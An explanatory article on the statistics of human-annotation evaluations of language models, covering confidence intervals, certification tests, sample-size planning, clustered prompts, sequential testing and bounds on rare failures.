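# Statistical guarantees for human annotation-based evaluation of LLM alignment: what they can and cannot certify

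## What a human evaluation of a language model measures

In a human evaluation of a language model, people judge the model's output. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text in reply to an input text, called a prompt. Developers use human evaluations to decide whether a model is fit for release, and researchers use them to compare models. Both often summarize the result by calling a model "aligned" with human judgement. The statistical methods for these studies are older than language models and come largely from fields such as polling and clinical trials. They can support quite strong claims if the people making those claims specify what they are about.

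In a small hypothetical study, a team collects 400 prompts, sends each one to a chatbot once, and saves the response. Each prompt and its response form an item. The team shows each item to one rater, who judges whether the response is acceptable. The recorded verdict is a label. Raters accept 368 of the 400 responses, or 92%, and the team announces that its chatbot is "92% aligned with human judgement".

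The average doesn't show which 32 responses failed, or how badly. The score is 92% whether the failures were 32 clumsy sentences or 32 dangerous drug doses. The announcement also makes a claim about the chatbot in general, although the labels cover only 400 responses that it happened to give. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment. The score is a noisy estimate of a quantity in some larger population, and two runs of the same model can produce scores that differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

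### Two claims under one name

People use "aligned with human judgement" for two different claims. The first is that people find a model's responses acceptable, or prefer them to another model's. The second is that the model, when asked to assess a response, gives the same verdict as people do.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, tested both. They put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots, and two of the authors labelled every response. They labelled 822 of ChatGPT's responses (73.1%) "aligned" with the Declaration. Then they asked models from the same four families to label the responses, and checked those verdicts against the human ones. The best model judge reached 0.898 on weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a judge both for finding the cases that deserve a label and for not giving the label to others. (They left out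 the responses that the humans had called "partially aligned", so the 0.898 describes agreement on the clearer cases.)

In these data, a lower share of misaligned responses did not go with better judging. Grok had the highest share of the four models, 42.1%, yet a Grok model was nearly as good a judge as the best one. Fanar, a Qatari model, had the lowest share, 10.2%, though another 12.5% of its responses were refusals or otherwise impossible to assess. As a judge with detailed instructions, a Fanar model caught only about 26% of the misaligned responses on which it returned a verdict.

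Some papers use "alignment" to mean only the judging claim. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) uses "aligning" to mean learning a correction that brings a model's labels closer to people's, and it measures accuracy against human labels on 300 test examples per task. The 92% in the running example describes the chatbot's writing, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would pick out the same 32 failures as the human annotators.

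### The target quantity

Before asking how precise the 92% is, one has to ask what it is an estimate of. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a discipline from clinical trials here: define the target first (the population, the handling of data and labels, the measurement, the way of averaging), and only then choose a formula. For the running example the natural target is the failure rate,

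$$\theta = \Pr(\text{rater } A \text{ rejects response } R \text{ to prompt } P),$$

where $P$ is a random draw from a stated population of prompts, $R$ is a random draw from the responses that one fixed version of the model can give to $P$, and $A$ is a random draw from a stated population of raters. The study's estimate of $\theta$ is 8%. Change any of these ingredients and $\theta$ becomes a different number, even if the model stays exactly as it was.

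What a human evaluation measures depends partly on its prompts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that "the outputs of a system" could mean its outputs in typical use or its outputs when people attack it, and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the measurement. Raad and colleagues wrote their questions to put pressure on a model's reasoning about rights, and they state that their misalignment rates do not describe ordinary use. Evaluators also choose how far to generalize beyond the prompts they used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider set because it also reflects which questions happened to be chosen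 for the test. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider set.

The choice of raters matters just as much. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". These raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Kraus and Kroll (2025, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*) wanted to know what the users of one company's product expected, so they recruited 86 people who matched those users in language, age, education and country, and kept the answers of the 80 who passed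 an attention check. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different values of $\theta$.

The rule for combining raters also affects the failure rate. Suppose 60% of the rater population would accept each of the chatbot's responses and 40% would reject it. The failure rate is zero if the human standard is the majority's verdict, but 40% if it is the verdict of a randomly chosen rater, as in the formula above.

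Responses form a population too, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly from one third to one across the questions. With ordinary sampling, its expected score is two thirds. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half, and its expected score rises to three quarters even though the model itself is unchanged. A team that lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore be measuring a different population of responses from the one its users see.

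The results also apply to a particular model version and date. Raad and colleagues collected responses between November 2025 and February 2026 from named versions such as ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, and call their results a snapshot. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming the product, and no statistical argument justifies applying the 92% to the replacement.

The raters' working conditions can change what an evaluation measures. In an earlier project on identifying patent inventors, Binette and co-workers let people start from the system's predictions and correct them. Binette and Reiter conclude that the project estimated how far those predictions were from a version in which people had fixed the sufficiently obvious errors, rather than the system's true accuracy. They think the project should have stated this distance as its target.

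### Standard errors, intervals and tests

Suppose the failure rate really is 8%. A second team that repeats the study with 400 fresh prompts could easily find 27 or 38 failures instead of exactly 32. The standard error is the typical size of this variation from one study to the next. For a share $\hat p$ based on $n$ independent labels, it is about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points here. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

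The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives roughly 89.3% to 94.7% acceptable. Other formulas do better when the share is close to 0 or 100%. The 95% describes the method. If many teams ran such studies and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target quantity.

People often want a yes-or-no answer from an evaluation. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the failure rate is at or above a threshold, and certifies the model only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. If the threshold is 10%, a model that fails exactly 10% of the time produces an average of 40 failures in 400 responses, but about one time in ten it produces 32 or fewer by chance. A team that tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly certifying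 such a model can therefore certify only if it sees 29 failures or fewer. The chatbot with 368 acceptable responses had 32 failures, so it does not pass, even though its 92% acceptance rate is above 90%.

A test makes a Type I error, or false certification, when it certifies a model whose failure rate is at or above the threshold, and a Type II error when it fails to certify a model whose failure rate is below it. Power is the chance of certifying a model that is below the threshold. With 400 prompts and the 29-failure rule, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 8% passes only about a third of the time, while one at 5% passes about 98% of the time. So a failed test is weak evidence against a model close to the threshold.

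This arithmetic assumes independent sampling, meaning that drawing one prompt does not affect which others are drawn. If the 400 prompts were 100 questions in four rewordings each, and the four always passed or failed together, the study would have only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 1.4. Such dependence is common. Miller, of Anthropic, found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

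The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula. A computer draws 400 labels at random from the 400 collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes the share of acceptable responses. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting shares approximates the standard error. Miller thinks the bootstrap is unnecessary for simple averages. It also doesn't account for dependence between prompts unless the computer redraws whole groups of related prompts together.

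### What a guarantee is

A statistical guarantee is a statement about how often a procedure errs when its assumptions hold. For instance, Feng and colleagues' guarantee limits the chance that a model at or above the threshold gets a certificate. Readers can easily reverse this and wrongly conclude that a certified model has a 95% chance of being good.

Suppose developers submit 110 chatbots to the 400-prompt test. One hundred have a failure rate of exactly 10%, and ten have a failure rate of 8%. About four of the hundred bad chatbots and three of the ten good ones pass. More than half of the certificates then go to chatbots that should not have one, even though the procedure has kept its guarantee. How much to trust a particular certificate also depends on the kinds of models people submit, and the 400 labels provide no information about that.

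### Label formats

The running example uses the simplest format, a yes or no label. Ouyang and colleagues also used it, asking raters, among other things, whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Yes/no labels give a failure rate directly, but someone has to decide how to classify borderline cases. Raad and colleagues gave 175 of ChatGPT's responses the middle label, "partially aligned". Counting those as acceptable raises ChatGPT's share of acceptable responses from 73.1% to 88.7%.

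Raters give each response a number on a rating scale. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), human ratings of a sample of responses averaged 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 from a model judge. An average of 4 can mean that every response earned a 4, or that three quarters earned a 5 and one quarter earned a 1. This difference is critical to a safety claim, and a team that wants a failure rate from ratings has to say in advance which scores count as failures.

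In a pairwise choice, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. People find comparisons natural, but the result only measures how good a model is relative to another. A model can be preferred to a weak one 85% of the time and still write many unacceptable responses.

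### What a certificate assumes

Suppose the team tests more prompts and this time certifies that its chatbot fails less than 10% of the time. The certificate depends on four assumptions, none of which the team can confirm from the labels alone.

A statistical guarantee assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population named in the claim. Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. This is reasonable for doing the algebra, but real test questions are rarely drawn this way. One could compute an interval of about 2.6 points either side of ChatGPT's 73.1% in *UDHRBench*, but it would describe a hypothetical population of further questions from the same two authors.

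One assumption is that the raters are a random sample of the people whose judgement the claim is about. Feng and colleagues avoid this assumption by assuming instead that each response has a single correct label, which human raters supply. They acknowledge that their assumption fails on subjective tasks, where people disagree, and that the problem remains open.

Human labels can be consistent without measuring the intended thing. Social scientists call something like "harmlessness" a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly, as height can. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence. Their rules were strict enough to make raters agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker,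 Texas Ranger*. A model that reproduced the raters' labels would reproduce the mistake as well, and *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes this point about studies that stop at agreement with human labels. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that any bias in the human labels passes into the certificate their method produces.

Finally, applying the result to real use assumes that the chatbot will behave as it did in the test. Wallach and colleagues note that even when a team samples real traffic at random, the result extends to other periods only if people keep using the system in much the same way. A chatbot that is not yet public has no traffic to sample. Replaying users' conversations with an older chatbot is a poor substitute, because what people type next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

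## How many prompts a claim needs

Suppose all four assumptions hold, so the 92% differs from the true value only by chance. The team then needs to know how large that difference could be and how many more prompts it would take to reduce it. Short formulas give both answers, which are often discouraging.

### Intervals for one proportion

The usual 95% interval, known as the normal interval, is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

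Its weakness is that the observed share also sets the margin of error. A team that sees too few failures by luck gets an estimate that is too good and an interval that is too narrow, both from the same stroke of luck. (With no failures at all the interval has zero width, a case that needs its own treatment.)

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every candidate value $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself would produce. Solving for the two end points gives

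$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. The binomial gives the probability of each possible number of failures $X$ in $n$ independent tries. If the team observed $k$ failures, the interval contains every failure rate $\theta$ for which $\Pr(X \le k)$ and $\Pr(X \ge k)$ are both at least 2.5%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any $n$ and $\theta$. Its coverage usually exceeds 95%, which is why Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer Wilson's interval in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

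Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, needs the least. For independent scores between 0 and 1, with any distribution at all,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of $t = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, or 6.8 points for 400 prompts.

| Method | Interval for 368 acceptable out of 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% to 94.7% | approximate, poor when failures are few |
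| Wilson | 88.9% to 94.3% | approximate, good in small samples |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.9% to 94.5% | at least 95% |
| Hoeffding | 85.2% to 98.8% | at least 95%, for any scores from 0 to 1 |

Hoeffding's bound is of little use for yes/no labels, because the exact interval also comes with a guarantee and is much narrower. The bound is more useful for ratings on a scale, which a team can convert to scores between 0 and 1 without knowing their distribution.

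To plan a study, one turns the formula around. For a margin of error $m$, the normal approximation gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

With $p = 0.92$, a margin of one point needs about 2,800 prompts, seven times what the team collected. A margin of half a point needs about 11,300. A team with no idea of the failure rate should plan for the worst case, $p = 0.5$, and collect 9,604 prompts for the one-point margin. Hoeffding's bound would require 18,445 for the same margin.

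A team can sometimes use fewer prompts by collecting several responses to each. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the random draw of prompts and a part that comes from the model's randomness on each prompt. More responses per prompt reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, a second response cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra responses are worthwhile when a computer does the grading. When people do it, each extra response needs another label, and for a fixed number of labels, drawing new prompts is always at least as precise as reusing old ones. Repeated responses therefore make sense mainly when prompts are scarce, for example because doctors have to write them.

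### The direct certification test

An interval describes a range, while a release decision usually involves a threshold. Feng and colleagues call a certification test like the one in the running example "direct" because it uses human labels alone, without any from a model judge. Its limit of 29 failures comes from the binomial distribution with a failure rate of exactly 10%, since a higher rate would make a low count even less likely:

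$$\Pr(X \le 32 \mid \theta = 0.10) = \sum_{k=0}^{32}\binom{400}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{400-k} \approx 0.103.$$

The chance of 29 or fewer failures is 3.6%, which is under the 5% limit, but the chance of 30 or fewer is 5.2%, so 32 failures are too many.

"Did not pass" is a rather wasteful way to report this. The same calculation, run over every possible threshold, gives an upper confidence limit of 10.6%: the highest failure rate that the 32 failures do not reject at the 5% level. The team can report that limit with the same error rate as the test, and a reader who cares about a 12% threshold can then see that the chatbot clears it. (The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is higher, 11.1%, because that interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

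The number of prompts the test needs depends mostly on how far the model is from the threshold. If the threshold is $\theta_0$ and the model's true failure rate is $\theta_1$, then approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{\theta_1(1-\theta_1)}}{\theta_0-\theta_1}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for a 5% chance of false certification and $z_\beta = 0.842$ for 80% power. A chatbot that really fails 8% of the time needs about 1,300 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. One that fails 5% of the time needs about 200. A developer who expects a model to be only slightly better than required should budget for the larger number, or expect to fail a good model most of the time.

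### Comparing two models

Suppose the team has a new version of the chatbot, and it hopes that 94% of responses are now acceptable instead of 92%. If it tests each version on its own random set of prompts, the number of prompts per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.13}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}550$$

for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With 400 prompts per version, the study would detect this improvement only about one time in five.

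The team can do much better by giving both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any chatbot, and in separate samples one version may draw more of these than the other. On shared prompts this source of noise cancels. Say that out of every 100 prompts, both versions fail on five, only the old version fails on three, and only the new version fails on one. The failure rates are then 8% and 6%, as before. But only the four prompts where the verdicts differ contribute to the difference, whose variance per prompt falls from 0.13 to

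$$0.03 + 0.01 - (0.03-0.01)^2 = 0.0396.$$

With pairing, about 780 shared prompts are enough. That takes 1,560 labels, compared with 5,100 for the unpaired design. Pairing would gain nothing if the two versions' failures were unrelated, but that would be unlikely for two versions of one chatbot, so pairing has little downside.

Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible, and concludes from a worked example that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference. The example contains an arithmetic error. With the stated variances of 1/12 and correlation of one half, the variance of the difference is 1/12 rather than 1/9, which reduces the required number of questions from 969 to about 730. Tests with a few hundred questions are still too small to detect the differences people use them to measure.

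### Related prompts and turns of one conversation

All of these numbers are for independent prompts. If the team's 400 items are four turns from each of 100 conversations, the team has fewer than 400 independent observations. A chatbot that misinterprets the first message will often repeat the error in later turns, and the user's later messages respond to its mistakes.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of $m$ items each,

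$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The result is the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. If $\rho$ is 0.3 for turns of a conversation, the 400 labels are worth about 210, and the normal margin grows from 2.7 points to 3.7.

A clustered standard error makes the correction from the data, without a separate estimate of $\rho$. If $s_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average, then

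$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so a group whose items all fail counts heavily. Miller found that the correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a set of school maths problems that each appear in many languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test.

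Drawing a test's prompts from only a few groups can add far more error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a collection in which templates generate many variants of each question. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but only 51% of those from the ten-template tests contained the true score. A computer graded these problems, but human labels wouldn't have removed the added error, because it came from the choice of problems.

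Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In tests of coding systems, Qiu found that only 3 to 4% of the variance lay between software projects, but 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered methods also need enough groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that redraws whole groups, and its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates but only 53% of the time with two software projects, because two projects give almost no information about how much projects differ. Qiu then estimated $\rho$ from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single attempts at a problem. A team evaluating a chatbot could do the same with conversations from a previous evaluation. If the claim is about single turns, labeling one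 turn from each of 400 conversations would be better still.

### The dispute over small samples

Miller (2024) advised calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal curve. This was an improvement on publishing scores without error bars, which is still common. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics.

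Bowyer and colleagues objected that many of the most informative tests are now too small for this approximation. They simulated evaluations so that the true accuracy would be known. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. At smaller sizes these intervals did much worse, and so did the bootstrap. Wilson's interval did well at all four sizes.

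A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any data. If all failure rates are equally plausible at the start, then after 32 failures in 400 the failure rate follows a Beta(33, 369) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution corresponds to 88.9% to 94.3% acceptable, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the Bayesian interval lets us say that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this particular range.

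The 92.5% figure is an average over good and bad models, so it doesn't directly describe a chatbot that people find acceptable 92% of the time. For such a chatbot, an exact binomial calculation with 100 prompts gives a coverage of about 90%. Nearly all the misses understate the failure rate, with about 9% of the intervals lying entirely below the true value. With 400 prompts, coverage returns to about 95%, but 3.5% of the intervals still lie entirely below the true failure rate, compared with 1.4% entirely above it. In the running example, the dispute is therefore mostly about the last half point of the interval, but that half point matters to someone who wants to certify safety, and they should use the exact calculation.

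Bowyer and colleagues refuse to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, and they seem right, because its accuracy depends largely on how many failures the team expects to see. Four hundred prompts to a chatbot that fails 1% of the time produce about four failures, and the approximation is then as poor as in a much smaller study of a chatbot that fails more often.

The disagreement is harder to dismiss for grouped prompts. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, clustered standard errors also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. But no method is best in every setting. Arawjo, who ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, found that a Bayesian method for paired yes/no results performs worse above about 125 items. Arawjo's software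 does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Stopping early

A fixed-sample test assumes that the team decided on 400 prompts beforehand. In practice, someone looks at the results as they come in and is tempted to stop when an early result is good.

Suppose the team also runs the certification test after 200 prompts, where 12 failures or fewer would pass. A chatbot that fails exactly 10% of the time would pass this early test 3.2% of the time. If it doesn't pass, the team tests it again at 400 prompts, with the usual limit of 29 failures. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of certifying this chatbot, but together they have a 5.6% chance. The chance of error grows with more tests. When someone compares two equally good models using a two-sided test at the 5% level, testing at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of finding a false difference to about 14%, and testing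 at ten raises it to about 19%. Someone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually find a false difference.

The simple remedy is to plan the looks and divide the 5% among them. Anytime-valid methods go further and keep their guarantee however often the team looks, and for whatever reason it stops. One such method for the 10% threshold keeps a running score that starts at 1. The team multiplies the score by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.056$ for each acceptable response and by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$ for each failure. These factors compare how probable the label is for a chatbot that fails 5% of the time with how probable it is for one that fails 10% of the time. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average factor is

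$$0.9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 1,$$

and for any higher failure rate it is below 1. The score therefore has no tendency to grow when the chatbot is bad. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The team can certify the chatbot as soon as its score reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of false certification, even if it looked after every label.

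This freedom makes the test stricter for a team that waits until the 400th prompt to check its score. The team can then have at most 24 failures, where the fixed test allowed 29. But a chatbot that truly fails 5% of the time passes after about 180 prompts on average. These factors work poorly for a chatbot that fails 8% of the time, because its score tends to shrink. Factors built around 8% would take about 1,270 prompts on average, close to the 1,300 that the fixed test needs for 80% power. The team may choose the factors in advance or adjust them using past labels, but it must choose each factor before seeing the label it applies to.

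Running this kind of test against every possible failure rate at once, and keeping the rates not yet rejected, produces a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one computed from the same labels, but the guarantee holds even if evaluators check the results after every label.

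### Many models and many metrics

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking one test's results repeatedly does. If a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Suppose the developer in the running example submits twenty versions of the chatbot, each with a failure rate of exactly 10% and each tested on a separate set of 400 prompts. The chance that at least one is certified, with 29 or fewer failures, is about 52%. If only one were certified, a press release about it would be accurate, but readers would learn very little from it unless it mentioned the other nineteen.

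The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. With twenty versions, each test has to meet a level of 0.25%, and the limit drops from 29 failures to 23. The correction works however the tests depend on each other, but it is often stricter than necessary. Arawjo points out that comparisons between models on the same items are strongly dependent, and recommends methods that account for this. The number of comparisons can also be surprisingly large. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts with a test set of 30 items has 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs.

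No correction is needed if the developer chooses the best version on one set of prompts and tests it on a fresh set. The winner's score on the first set is biased upwards because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Its score on the fresh set doesn't have this bias, provided that the developer tests only once and publishes the result whatever it is.

### What official guidance requires

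Government guidance from 2026 tells evaluators to consider these matters but sets no clear numerical bar. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a January draft of voluntary practices. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. The advice accompanying Keller and colleagues' work for NIST is that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for choosing a method, and it leaves the decision to the evaluator. A later NIST draft in the series, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task, and is open for comment until February 22.

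In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items. It advises evaluators to balance power against their budget, but sets no minimum sample size or required level of power.

The same document summarizes part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that the study supports its conclusion about the thing it tested, and external validity means that the results carry over from the test to real conditions. An evaluator could hardly demonstrate internal validity with far too few prompts, but the three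 terms do not imply a specific sample size, and the summary does not give one.

Most of this advice is also about a different kind of study. The team with 400 prompts and 32 failures is running a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Network's document covers automatic grading of model capabilities and excludes both propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results.

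## Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose the team in the running example counts only responses that could seriously injure someone, and its raters find none among the 400. The normal interval then has zero width, even though a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses would give none in 400 responses about two thirds of the time.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which it reaches 5%:

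$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and advises surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. For the team's 400 prompts, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

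| Labels, all acceptable | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures per day at 1 million responses a day | At 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 1,000 |

The last column is realistic, since people already query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). The last row is much less realistic, because three million labels at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

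These are upper limits, so the chatbot's true failure rate may be far lower. But even a good chatbot can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit for 3,000 labels, a sample of 3,000 will have no failures only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of no failures, the true rate has to be about one-thirteenth of the limit. One failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. A team that finds one and retrains the chatbot to fix it needs 3,000 new prompts, because the retraining has fitted the chatbot to the old ones.

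*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can bound a failure rate at no lower than 0.57%. A clean run on it is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, so the test distinguishes those two rates well. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones, which seems right.

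The limit also applies only to the unit the team counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The published figures are therefore enough to calculate an interval for prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for responses, which are what users receive.

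Adding up the limits for separate failures exaggerates the total risk. Suppose the team tests for ten kinds of dangerous failure, each on its own 3,000 prompts, and finds none. The ten limits of 0.1% add up to 1%. But the chance that all ten samples contain no failures depends on the sum of the ten rates, so the rule of three bounds that sum at 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding limits compounds their pessimism.

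### When raters miss failures

So far every label has been correct. Real raters overlook some failures and object to some good responses. Their detection rate $D$ is the share of truly bad responses that they flag as bad, and their false alarm rate $F$ is the share of truly good responses that they flag. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, then

$$\text{flagged share} = D\theta + F(1-\theta) = F + (D-F)\,\theta.$$

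Raters who catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses are good by most standards. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, they flag $0.01 + 0.89 \times 0.001$, or about 1.1%, of responses. In a sample of 3,000, that is about 33 flags, of which fewer than three, or about 8%, are real failures. A team that reported the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of eleven.

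One can solve the equation for $\theta$, but the answer is very sensitive to $F$. If the team assumes a false alarm rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 1%, its estimate of the failure rate is 0.32%, three times too high. If it assumes 1.2%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a 1% false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labels on responses already known to be good.

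A cheaper remedy is to have experts recheck the 33 flagged responses, which should remove most of the false alarms. However, this won't catch failures that the raters missed among the other 2,967 responses.

Missed failures also weaken the bound from a sample with no flags. If the raters flag none of 3,000 responses, the rule of three bounds the flagged share at 0.1%. The flagged share is at least $D\theta$, so the true rate can be as high as 0.1% divided by $D$, or 0.17% with 60% detection. If raters never notice a certain kind of failure, such as a subtly wrong drug dose, no number of their labels can bound its rate.

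### Looking where failures are likely

Most prompts are harmless, and labels on them are largely wasted. Suppose the team can pick out the 1% of prompts that ask about medicines, and samples 3,000 of those. If it finds no dangerous responses, it can put the failure rate on these prompts at no more than 0.1%, so they add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. This is a hundredfold improvement only if the other 99% of prompts produce practically no dangerous responses. If the team checks this with another 3,000 labels, the overall limit goes back to about 0.1%, even if it finds no failures, because nearly all of the gain came from the assumption about where failures happen.

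Importance sampling applies the same idea more generally. The tester draws cases from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and weights each one by how likely it is under the real distribution $p$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is a thousand times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

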